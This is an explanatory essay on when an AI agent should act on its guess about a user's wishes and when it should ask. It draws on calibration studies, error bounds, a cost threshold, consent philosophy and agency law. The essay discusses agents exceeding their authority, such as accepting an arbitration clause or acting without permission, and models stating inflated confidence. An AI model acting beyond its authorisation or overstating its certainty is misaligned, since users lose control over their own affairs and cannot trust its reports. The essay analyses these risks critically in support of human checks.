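Digital twins can reproduce a well-known human tendency without predicting which people show it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their twins across 12 behavioural experiments. In one, on how framing affects people's choices, the twins showed a slightly larger effect than the people did. But after allowing for that shared effect, the correlation between individuals and their twins was 0.003. The median across the experiments was 0.028.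 *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, also concludes that a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model can predict individuals.

Shopping histories carry some information about the individual. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) tested predictions of which of 11 product categories a person would shop for in later sessions. Repeating the categories in the person's history scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right categories and penalises wrong ones. The best of the comparison methods that prompted Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.57. The predictions contained many errors, even though a product category is much broader than a particular order.

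Some reported accuracy figures are adjusted for people's own inconsistency, so they need to be read with care. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers may divide a twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. One set of twins that Peng and colleagues discuss scored 72% before this adjustment and 88% after it, which implies that the people themselves scored only about 82%. The adjustment is a fair way to assess the model, but it doesn't help the user, because an agent that perfectly reproduces last month's answer is still wrong if the user has since changed their mind.

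### What relatives know

Someone who has lived with a person for decades knows far more about them than an agent with a year of receipts. Doctors often ask relatives what a patient who can't decide would have chosen, so medicine has evidence of how well such people guess when the stakes are high. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, draw on a review of 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their relatives or other stand-ins tried to guess the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the stand-ins were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment wishes with them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% in studies concerning dementia.

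Stand-ins are right much more often when patients agree with one another. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and stand-ins about an imagined stroke. When the choice was between a standard clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and the stand-ins guessed correctly 96% of the time. Assuming that every patient wanted the drug would have been slightly more accurate. Patients were much more evenly split on whether to join one kind of clinical trial, and the stand-ins guessed correctly only 49% of the time. Yet the stand-ins' average certainty fell only from 8.4 to 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

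*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found overconfidence among 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over about their partner's end-of-life wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share who gave exactly the right answer ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Those who felt surer tended to be more accurate, so their confidence was of some use to a doctor, but many of them were still wrong.

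A correct answer about what someone wants can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably.

An agent's overall success rate can mislead in the same way as the stand-ins' 96%. If nearly every user wants their flight confirmation saved, an agent can guess this correctly almost every time without knowing anything about the individual. That record is no reason to trust its guess about whether a particular user would accept an arbitration clause.

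### Whether the agent's confidence can be trusted

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, a tester groups many of the agent's past guesses by confidence, then compares the confidence in each group with the share of guesses that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict whether a user of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike another user's comment, given between 3 and 72 of that user's earlier reactions. A small off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters was right 54% of the time. It was on average 75% confident when it was right and 72% confident when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost no help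 in spotting mistakes. Using only the share of comments the user had liked before was more accurate, at 59%, and cut the calibration error from 20 percentage points to about 6.

Training can fix much of this. After Schwager and colleagues trained the model on the reactions of 3,247 other users, its accuracy rose to 76% and its calibration error fell to 0.6 points. It was still wrong about roughly a quarter of reactions, but its confidence now closely matched its accuracy.

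An agent can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual. In the lottery experiment, an agent that reported 65% confidence every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated. But that confidence would have been useless for deciding when to ask, because it would have been the same for everyone.

Calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined models that recommend items from a catalogue. Across 12 combinations of model and catalogue, average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Confidence depended mostly on the model and hardly changed with the difficulty of the catalogue. An agent's calibration therefore needs to be checked separately for groceries and for insurance.

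### What twelve coffee orders can prove

Suppose an agent has guessed correctly *n* times in a row and never been wrong. If its true error rate is *e*, and each guess is independent with the same chance of error, the probability of such a run is (1 − *e*)^*n*. A high error rate makes a long run unlikely, so the run is evidence against high rates. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound:

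1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For long runs this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the *rule of three*. For the twelve coffee orders, the exact formula gives 22% and the approximation gives 25%.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives an estimate instead of a bound. It first treats every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updates on the evidence. After *n* correct guesses and no errors, the estimated chance that the next guess is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2). For the coffee, that is 1/14, or about 7%.

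| Correct guesses, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Rule-of-succession estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 12 | 22% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Getting the error rate down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct guesses by the first method and about 1,000 by the second. At one coffee order a month, that is 250 or 83 years. One wrong guess among the twelve would raise the upper bound to 34% and the estimate to 14%.

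These figures are optimistic if the guesses aren't independent. If the user set up a monthly order once and then forgot about it, the record contains one decision, and the bound is 95%. An agent that searches for unbroken runs will also find some that are just luck. If it tracks 200 products, each of which the user wants in 80% of months, about 14 will show an unbroken year, although the user will still not want each of them one month in five.

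The agent starts at the top of the table for car insurance, because it has never seen this user decide whether to switch to a policy with a higher excess. If it guessed one such decision correctly each year, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 45% after five years. It can't also count its correct guesses about coffee orders, because the formula assumes that every guess has the same chance of being wrong.

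### What other users' data can add

Data from other people can give an agent a better starting point than treating every error rate as equally likely. Suppose a shop has records of thousands of customers who bought the same coffee every month for twelve months, and 2% of them didn't want it in the thirteenth. If a user has the same history and the agent knows nothing else that sets them apart, 2% is a better estimate of the chance that they won't want the coffee next month than the 7% the agent would get by starting with every rate equally likely.

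Such data can predict patients' wishes about as well as personal knowledge does. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right about patients' wishes in 78.5% of cases, and the stand-ins were right in 78.4%. The scenarios in this comparison were probably easier than those in the full review.

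But other people's data can't show whether this user is an exception. If an agent makes 3,000 correct guesses about 3,000 different users, its average error rate is probably below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% could mean that the agent is wrong about every user once in a thousand guesses, or that it is always wrong about one user in a thousand. Errors may also be more common in some groups. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins tended to be less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or less moderate political views.

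*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) considers AI systems that would predict a patient's wishes from their digital records. Marchegiani argues that if the records contain relevant evidence about the patient, people can examine it directly, and if they don't, the system can at best fall back on what similar people want. The same distinction applies when an agent is deciding whether to send a user's passport number to a hotel. Most guests may be happy to send theirs, but unless the agent can point to something this user has said or done about sharing identity documents, its confidence is based on other guests.

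## Calculating how sure the agent must be

An agent that is 93% sure what its user wants still needs a rule for deciding whether that is sure enough to act. In decision theory, the rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this rule to software that offers help unprompted.

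Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then either did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. The choice depended on that probability and on how good or bad each option would be if the user wanted help and if they didn't. Asking was usually a bit worse than acting when the user wanted help, because it took longer, but much better than acting when they didn't.

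As the probability rises, the best option therefore changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting. LookOut needed only the two probabilities at which these changes happen. Users could set these probabilities directly, or rate the outcomes and let the program calculate them.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user still had to save the appointment. It also took a more limited action when it had less information. If it couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. An agent that spends money or sends documents can do much more harm, so the size of the loss matters more.

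### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the user wants the action.
- *G* is what the user gains if the agent does something they want.
- *L* is what the user loses if the agent does something they don't want.
- *c* is what it costs the user to deal with a question.

Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* the rest of the time, so it is worth:

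*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If the user always answers correctly, an agent that asks will act only when the user wants it to. The user never suffers the loss, but pays for the question either way. Asking is therefore worth:

*pG* − *c*

Acting is at least as good as asking when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ *pG* − *c*. Removing *pG* from both sides leaves:

(1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c*

In words, the agent should act if the expected loss from a wrong guess is no more than the cost of a question. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

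*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*

The gain doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking because the user gets it either way. But asking is better than doing nothing only if *pG* is more than *c*. Suppose that getting the coffee on time is worth $2 to the user, a mistaken order costs $5, and a question costs $0.50. The agent should do nothing if *p* is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 90%, and act if it is 90% or more.

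If the coffee were worth only $0.40, asking would cost more than it could gain. The agent would then choose between acting and doing nothing, and acting would be better when *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), or about 93%.

Many questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of several flights the user prefers. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule for these. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of its best choice now. It asks the question when the difference is greater than the burden of asking. For a yes-or-no question about an action the agent would otherwise take, the difference is (1 − *p*)*L*, so the rule is the same as the one above.

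In one test, an agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. With GPT-4.1, an older model, the value-of-information rule asked an average of 1.5 questions and scored as well as a fixed policy of asking four. A fixed 90% confidence threshold, which ignores the stakes, did worse than the rule in an example with two tasks, guessing an animal and diagnosing an illness, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess. With the threshold, the agent asked 17 questions about the animal, although its guess was already right after eight, and it stopped too early on the illness and got it wrong. With the value-of-information rule, it asked fewer questions about the animal and more about the illness, and got both right. The rule did less well when each question carried a very large penalty, and at the largest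 penalty tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking nothing scored better.

### How much evidence the threshold demands

The table assumes that a question costs $0.50, the value of about 30 seconds to someone who values their time at $60 an hour. The last two columns show how many correct guesses in a row an agent would need to reach each threshold from the user's history alone, one using the rule of succession and the other the 95% upper bound.

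| Loss if unwanted | Confidence required | Correct guesses needed, by the estimate | Correct guesses needed, by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 90% | 8 | 29 |
| $50 | 99% | 98 | about 300 |
| $500 | 99.9% | 998 | about 3,000 |
| $5,000 | 99.99% | 9,998 | about 30,000 |

When the loss is ten times larger, the agent can tolerate only a tenth of the error rate and needs about ten times as many observations. At one guess a month, the agent needs eight years to collect enough observations to risk even a $50 loss, by the more lenient method. A user's own record can therefore justify small repeated purchases, but almost never an action that could cost hundreds of dollars.

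The agent can sometimes reduce the loss from a mistake instead of gathering more evidence. If a mistaken flight booking would cost $500, the agent needs 99.9% confidence. If it books a fare that the user can cancel for $20, it needs 97.5%, provided the user will notice the booking in time to cancel.

### Two verdicts on the coffee

The agent must be 90% sure before it orders the coffee, which the user has wanted twelve times in a row. The rule of succession puts the chance of a mistake at about 7%, so by that estimate the agent is 93% sure and should order. If it uses the upper bound on that chance, 22%, it is only 78% sure and should ask. The expected loss from ordering is $0.36 with the estimate and $1.10 with the upper bound, compared with $0.50 for asking.

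The lower figure fits the formula better, because an expected value is calculated from the agent's best estimate of the probability, and the upper bound is deliberately cautious. The choice hardly matters for one user's coffee, since an unnecessary question wastes about 14 cents if the lower figure is right, and ordering without asking costs an average of 60 cents more than asking if the higher one is right. A cautious limit makes more sense when the possible loss is large or the same threshold will apply to many people.

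Both calculations use the user's record. An agent that relies instead on an AI model's stated confidence may do much worse. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions about financial documents and state their confidence from 0 to 100. When GPT-5.6-sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had only the relevant files, its average confidence was 98.5, but only 83% of its answers were right. If it were equally overconfident about coffee, it would easily pass the 90% threshold, even though each order would carry an expected loss of about $0.85.

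Overconfidence varied between models. When Anthropic's Fable 5 gave its confidence as 90 or more, it was right 95% of the time with only the relevant files and 89% of the time when it had to find those files among others. The test used only 41 questions, and reading documents differs from guessing preferences. Still, the six models tested tended to fail on the same questions, so a second model's agreement would probably be a weak safeguard.

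*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence was consistently too high. Stated confidence could still help rank decisions by certainty, but a developer would have to correct it against actual results before using it as *p*. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studies a similar choice, in which a small model decides whether to hand a problem to a stronger one. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using imperfect confidence has an upper limit, which depends on how badly calibrated the confidence is, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule.

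### What a question costs at the moment

A question can cost more than $0.50. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption would cost them $2, the threshold for a $5 loss falls from 90% to 60%. For a $500 loss, it falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%. The user's convenience should therefore affect small decisions much more than serious ones.

But a busy user isn't always a reason to act without asking. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises *L* and with it the threshold. The agent can also wait. Tang and colleagues count the chance to learn more and step in later as part of the value of staying silent. LookOut, for instance, waited longer before offering help with longer emails, because users wanted more time to read them.

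Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. A user can answer "Shall I order the usual coffee?" in a second or two, but might need an hour for "Which of these policies do you want?" *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds a penalty for questions that are demanding or poorly justified, instead of only counting questions.

When one person supervises several agents, each question can also delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, to answering and to each period that a task remains unfinished. It proves that no policy that treats each agent's task in isolation can be optimal. In simulations, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. An agent also does better to ask early if it has other work to do while it waits,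 because it then loses less time to waiting.

### Losses that are hard to price

The formula requires a value for *L*, but nobody knows how much a user loses, in dollars, when a passport number reaches the wrong person. Whoever sets the limits can still use the formula by working backwards from a threshold to the loss it implies. An agent that acts at confidence *p* is treating the loss as no greater than *c*/(1 − *p*). If it sends the passport number when it is 99% sure, it is treating an unwanted disclosure as costing the user no more than $50. Someone who thinks that figure is far too low should raise the threshold. Horvitz points out that anyone who picks a threshold directly has implicitly put values on the outcomes.

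*L* is an average over everything that might go wrong, so leaving out rare disasters can make the threshold too low. Suppose an unwanted switch of car insurance normally costs the user $100 to put right, but one time in 1,000 it also leaves them without cover for a $200,000 claim. The average loss is $300, so the threshold is 99.8%. If the agent ignored the rare case, it would set *L* at $100 and the threshold at 99.5%.

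Even a correctly calculated average loss may let the agent act when it should ask. A one-in-1,000 chance of owing $200,000 has the same average loss as losing $200 for certain. But people buy insurance partly because they consider the small chance of a huge loss worse, and someone with $5,000 in savings has good reason to see it that way.

Tang and colleagues deal with this by adding a separate limit on the probability of a severe loss, which applies however large the expected benefit is. Suppose the agent may take at most a one-in-a-million chance of making an unwanted switch that costs the user more than $10,000. Because one unwanted switch in 1,000 costs that much, the agent may be wrong about the user's wishes at most once in 1,000 times. It must therefore be 99.9% sure, which is stricter than the 99.8% from the average.

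The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of how often a mistake leads to disaster. That estimate has to come from knowledge of insurance claims and policy exclusions, because no single user's history is long enough to provide it.

### One threshold for millions of users

A company usually sets the same rule for all its users. Suppose ten million people each have an agent that takes one action a month with a possible loss of $500, and every agent acts at exactly 99.9% confidence. About 10,000 people a month will get something they didn't want, and together they will lose $5 million. Asking everybody would instead cause ten million small interruptions, which at 50 cents each also add up to $5 million. The formula treats these outcomes as equal, although acting without asking puts the whole loss on 10,000 people and asking spreads it over all ten million.

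Mistakes may also happen all at once, because the same fault in an agent can affect everyone who uses it. If a software update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, errors in the next round of actions would cost 100,000 people a total of $50 million, possibly before anyone noticed. Companies can limit the damage by trying each change on a small share of users first.

A threshold chosen from past data should include a margin, since one that just meets the target on old cases can easily miss it on new ones. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested this for automatic decisions such as whether to block an input. Simple ways of choosing a threshold exceeded the intended risk in about half of the settings, while a method that allows for the limited amount of data exceeded it in 7.8%.

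*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which of an agent's actions need a check, uses a standard formula for the margin. For a threshold fixed in advance and losses scored from 0 to 1, the true average loss is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no more than the observed average plus:

√(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent examples and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If *δ* is 5%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 examples, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires about 1.5 million. These numbers are far higher than under the rule of three, because the formula also covers records that contain mistakes. A large company could collect that many examples, but they would establish only the average risk across its users. *CASEL* takes one example from each task, because actions within a task aren't independent.

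### Careless answers

The threshold 1 − *c*/*L* assumes that users always answer correctly. Suppose instead that they approve a share *r* of the actions they don't want, perhaps because they click "yes" without reading. Asking now prevents only part of the loss, and is worth:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*rL* − *c*

Comparing this with the value of acting gives a new threshold:

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/((1 − *r*)*L*)

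For a $50 loss and a $0.50 question, the required confidence changes as follows:

| Unwanted actions that users approve | Confidence above which acting beats asking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 0% |

The worse the answers are, the less confident the agent has to be to act without asking, so the formula seems to justify asking less often when the questions are bad. A company whose confirmation messages are so confusing that users approve everything could use the formula to argue for removing the messages, when it should improve them.

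Even when the agent is sure enough to meet the lower threshold, acting may not be the best choice, because the agent can also do nothing. Suppose the action would gain the user $2, users approve 90% of unwanted actions when asked, and the agent is 92% sure. The expected value is −$2.16 for acting and −$2.26 for asking, so acting is slightly better than asking, but doing nothing is worth $0 and is better than both. In this example, acting is better than doing nothing only if the agent is more than 96% sure.

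*CASEL* applies the same reasoning to any imperfect check, which is worth making if the expected harm it removes exceeds its cost. In Shaikh's version, a helper gives the right answer with probability *q*, and the small model should hand over to it when its own confidence is below *q* − *c*/*L*. If the helper is right 99% of the time, the threshold can never exceed 99%, however large the loss. That makes sense when the choice is between two error-prone problem solvers, but it is less suitable when the helper is the user, who usually knows what they want and makes mistakes mainly when they aren't paying attention.

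Unreliable answers can also be a reason to ask twice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a person who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and mildly prefers quick results. In that case, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once before acting. The confirmation helps because, in the model, a wrong first answer doesn't make a wrong second answer more likely. But a user who approved the first message without reading it may well do the same with the second.

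### Where to put checks in a long task

The formula covers one action at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) study when the agent should stop and have the user check its work. Stopping after every step saves the user little or no work, but if the agent stops only at the end, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

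The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents and saw a common pattern. A person checks whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they go back through the steps to find the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the rest.

Their model gives each of these stages a time and each step a probability of success. It assumes that once a step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong until the user intervenes. For any two possible checkpoints, the expected time is the sum of:

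- the time to check the work at the later checkpoint;
- the probability that all the steps between them are right, multiplied by the expected time to finish from there;
- for each step where the first mistake could be, the probability that it is there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task.

The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. In a five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule has a check after every remaining step except step 4.

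Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and each step had an assumed success rate of 87.5% to 93%. At those rates, an agent would complete a task without a mistake about a third of the time. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at times calculated with the model and once with a single check at the end. They also did one task in which the agent made no mistakes.

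The intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%). Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred these checks and seven preferred to check only at the end. The checks helped most when the mistake was early, saving about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% when it was in the middle and added 4.5% when it was late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to review.

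These savings would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent, because six of the seven tasks each person did contained a mistake. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after almost every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when they succeeded 99% of the time.

A single check at the end is fine for a spreadsheet, but it comes too late if the ninth step sent an email to the wrong person. The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any mistake, so it treats the email like any other step. It also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, which is often untrue when they depend on preferences. When an agent in the eight-person study chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, participants found it hard to say whether that was a mistake.

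The model is therefore most useful for scheduling checks on work that the agent can redo. For example, an agent filling a shopping basket could use the model to decide when the user should check the basket, but paying needs a separate rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work study mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is estimated to be.

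## When no degree of confidence replaces permission

The threshold formula can't justify a mandatory check before every high-stakes action, because it lets an agent act without asking once it is sure enough. Such a check makes sense only if the agent needs the user's actual permission, however likely the user is to agree. Someone who takes a neighbour's car for an hour may be right that the neighbour would have lent it, but the neighbour can still reasonably complain that nobody asked.

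### A ledger that guesses can't change

Tang and colleagues formalize this view with a permission ledger that the agent's guesses about the user can't change. If the user keeps accepting the agent's suggestions, the agent learns that the user likes them, but the ledger stays the same. Even a remark such as "you could probably handle my insurance" doesn't change the ledger until the system has verified that the user meant it as permission.

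The agent picks the best action that the ledger permits and that stays within the model's limit on severe losses. Tang and colleagues reject treating missing authorisation as a penalty in the calculation, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh it. An agent that doesn't know whether it has authorisation must not act, but it may still ask.

An agent can therefore also use a question to get permission. Suppose it is 99.99% sure that the user wants to switch car insurance. The switch would be worth $240 to the user, and an unwanted switch would cost them $500. The expected loss from a wrong guess is five cents and a question costs 50 cents, so under the threshold formula the agent should switch without asking. With the ledger, the agent can't switch yet. It can ask, which is worth about $239, or do nothing, which is worth $0. The agent will learn almost nothing new about what the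 user wants from the answer, but a yes will permit the switch.

In this example, the stricter rule costs the user 45 cents. If the user answers correctly and in time, the rule never costs more than the question does. That is a small cost for something a household does once a year, especially since the agent's confidence may be too high. If its actual chance of being right were 95%, switching without asking would lose the user $25 on average.

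### Why "they would have agreed" isn't enough

Philosophers use *hypothetical consent* to mean agreement that a person would have given but didn't. Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In one of his examples, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, not knowing its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that the owner would have agreed to that price on Monday.

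Actual consent changes what other people may do. An operation that is ordinary medicine with a patient's consent is usually an assault without it. The patient controls that change and can refuse for a bad reason or for none, set conditions, or change their mind. An agent that acts on a prediction takes this control away from the user, even when the prediction is right. A user who would have agreed to send a hotel their passport number might have insisted on phoning first to check that the hotel is real.

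Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, and separates two concerns about autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's affairs, and *nonalienation* is living in line with one's deepest commitments. What someone would have agreed to is evidence of whether a decision fits their commitments, but acting on that evidence doesn't give them the final say.

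The distinction helps explain why a surgeon should consider what an unconscious patient would have wanted. The patient can't decide at that moment, so the surgeon can at least respect their values, for example by not giving blood to someone known to refuse it on religious grounds. When an agent can reach the user by phone, the user can decide for themselves, and the agent's guess is still useful for choosing what to propose.

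Real consent has problems too. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) calls it both extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses people whose preferences have adapted to their circumstances. Someone who has only ever seen bad insurance policies may readily agree to another. An agent can therefore reasonably use what it knows about a user to question a request they have made. This leaves the decision with the user, unlike using that knowledge to make a decision they haven't made.

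Silence can sometimes be real consent, which philosophers call *tacit* consent. John Locke thought that merely travelling on a country's roads was tacit consent to its government. David Hume answered in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard if he can leave only by jumping into the sea. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), A. John Simmons set out when silence counts as consent. The person must know that someone is seeking their consent, have a reasonable and clearly defined time to object, and be able to object easily and without serious harm.

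An agent that writes "I'll order your usual coffee at noon tomorrow unless you stop me" could meet these conditions, provided the user reads the message in time. A company could not meet them by mentioning the practice on page nine of its terms of service.

### Who makes the guess and who answers for it

A company that builds an agent may earn more when the agent acts. Suppose an insurer pays the company $40 for each new customer. Even if nobody cheats, that payment could influence the many small choices developers make about what counts as evidence that a user wants to switch insurers. Those choices could raise the agent's stated confidence from 95% to 99.9%, and the user can't object because they see neither figure. If the agent needs permission, the company can still word the question to encourage a yes, but the user can refuse before the switch.

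Permission also makes it clearer who is responsible. A user who approves a policy after seeing its excess has chosen it, and an insurer or a court can check the record. If an agent wrongly guesses that a user wants a policy and switches them to it, nobody chose that policy for that user, and the company can show only that its estimates are usually right.

Companies could also abuse a permission requirement by asking for approval mainly to shift blame onto users. Users should be held responsible for what they approve only if they had a fair chance to understand the question.

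### The case against a strict rule

Instructions leave most of the work unstated. Someone who asks an agent to book a table for two on Friday hasn't said whether it may give the restaurant their name, accept a table near the door or decline the newsletter. If an agent makes 200 such choices a day and each question costs the user 50 cents, asking about all of them costs $100 a day. Listing every permitted step in advance would be just as tedious, and users often delegate a task because they don't know the steps.

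The ledger can't remove guesswork either, because somebody has to interpret its entries. If a user authorises an agent "to keep the kitchen stocked", that presumably covers the usual coffee, may cover a more expensive brand when the usual one has sold out, and probably doesn't cover a new kettle. Tang and colleagues' formula starts from the set of actions that the ledger permits. To work out that set from an ordinary sentence, the agent has to estimate what the user meant, so the formula still depends on probability.

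Sometimes the user can't answer. If an airline cancels a flight at 2 a.m. and the next one has one seat left, an agent that must wait for permission may lose the seat while the user sleeps. The rule then costs the user the value of the seat, which could be hundreds of dollars, instead of 50 cents.

Someone who judges actions only by their consequences can also explain why permission matters without giving it special status. People dislike being bypassed, even when the guess about what they want is right. Call the cost of this *W*. With *p*, *L* and *c* as before, acting is at least as good as asking only if:

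(1 − *p*)*L* + *W* ≤ *c*

If *W* is ten cents for the coffee, the threshold rises from 90% to 92%, and an agent that is 93% sure should still order. If a user would mind an unrequested insurance switch as much as losing $20, no value of *p* is high enough, because *W* alone is more than the user would lose by answering a question. Under the formula, then, no degree of confidence replaces permission when the user would rather answer a question than have the agent decide for them, even correctly.

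Both approaches tell the agent to ask an available user about the insurance, so they differ only when asking is impossible or very burdensome. Under the formula, a $400 seat outweighs a $20 annoyance, while the ledger model forbids acting without authorisation whatever the benefit. A fixed list of protected actions also has a practical advantage. Nobody can observe *W* directly, so a company that wants its agent to act more often can assume that *W* is small.

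### How the law mixes the two

The law on people who act for others has long recognized both explicit and implied permission. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an account of US law on the subject, calls the person represented the *principal*. *Express authority* covers what the principal has stated, and *implied authority* covers what the principal's words or conduct imply, including the steps needed to do the job.

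Under the *Restatement*, a human agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants them to act. An assistant told to "keep us in coffee" may choose the shop, but one who has only seen their employer buy coffee every month probably has no authority to order it, even if they guess correctly that the employer wants more. An employer can also communicate permission through conduct. If the assistant orders coffee several times and the employer knowingly pays without complaint, the assistant can reasonably take this as permission to continue.

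These rules govern people and companies, not software, but they suggest that twelve orders the agent placed and the user knowingly accepted come closer to permission than twelve orders the user placed, which show what the user likes.

Agency law also makes implied authority depend on the consequences. The *Restatement* advises particular caution about three kinds of act:

- unlawful acts;
- acts that bring the principal no economic benefit, such as gifts;
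- acts with significant legal consequences separate from the transaction that the principal asked for.

In *Johnson v. Kindred Healthcare* (2014), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a man's appointment of his wife to make his health-care decisions did not give her authority to sign a nursing home's arbitration agreement for him. An AI agent that accepts an arbitration clause to try out a service similarly goes beyond its task.

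A *power of attorney* is a document that authorises someone to act for another person, often in case that person becomes unable to decide. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law that many US states have adopted, gives such a document broad effect. A general grant of authority over real estate allows the agent to sell the principal's house, and a general grant over insurance allows them to cancel one policy and buy another. But the agent may do the following only if the document expressly says so:

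- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime;
- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, which decide who gets jointly owned property when one owner dies;
- create or change a beneficiary designation, such as who receives a life insurance payout;
- delegate the agent's own authority to someone else;
- waive the principal's right to benefit from certain annuities and retirement plans;
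- exercise powers that the principal holds on behalf of other people.

Even a document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do doesn't grant these powers. On the Act's optional form, the principal initials each one separately, after a warning about what it could do to their property.

An agent needs a special grant to make a $100 gift but not to sell a $400,000 house, so the list doesn't depend on the amount of money involved. The principal receives the proceeds of a fair sale but gets nothing in return for a gift, and a dishonest agent could make the gift to themselves. For a similar reason, an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use the power to acquire an interest in the principal's property unless the document allows it.

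An agent may still need to infer what the principal wants after receiving an express grant of power. For example, an agent may make gifts only if the document expressly allows it, and must then follow the principal's objectives as far as the agent knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest.

### A combined rule

An AI agent could follow the same pattern. It would need explicit authorisation covering any action of a kind listed as protected. Any other action would have to fall within what the user's instruction states or fairly implies. Inside that scope, the agent would use the threshold to decide whether to act on its best guess or ask. Tang and colleagues' limit on severe losses would apply throughout.

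Here is how the rule might treat the four cases, if the user had given a broad instruction in each:

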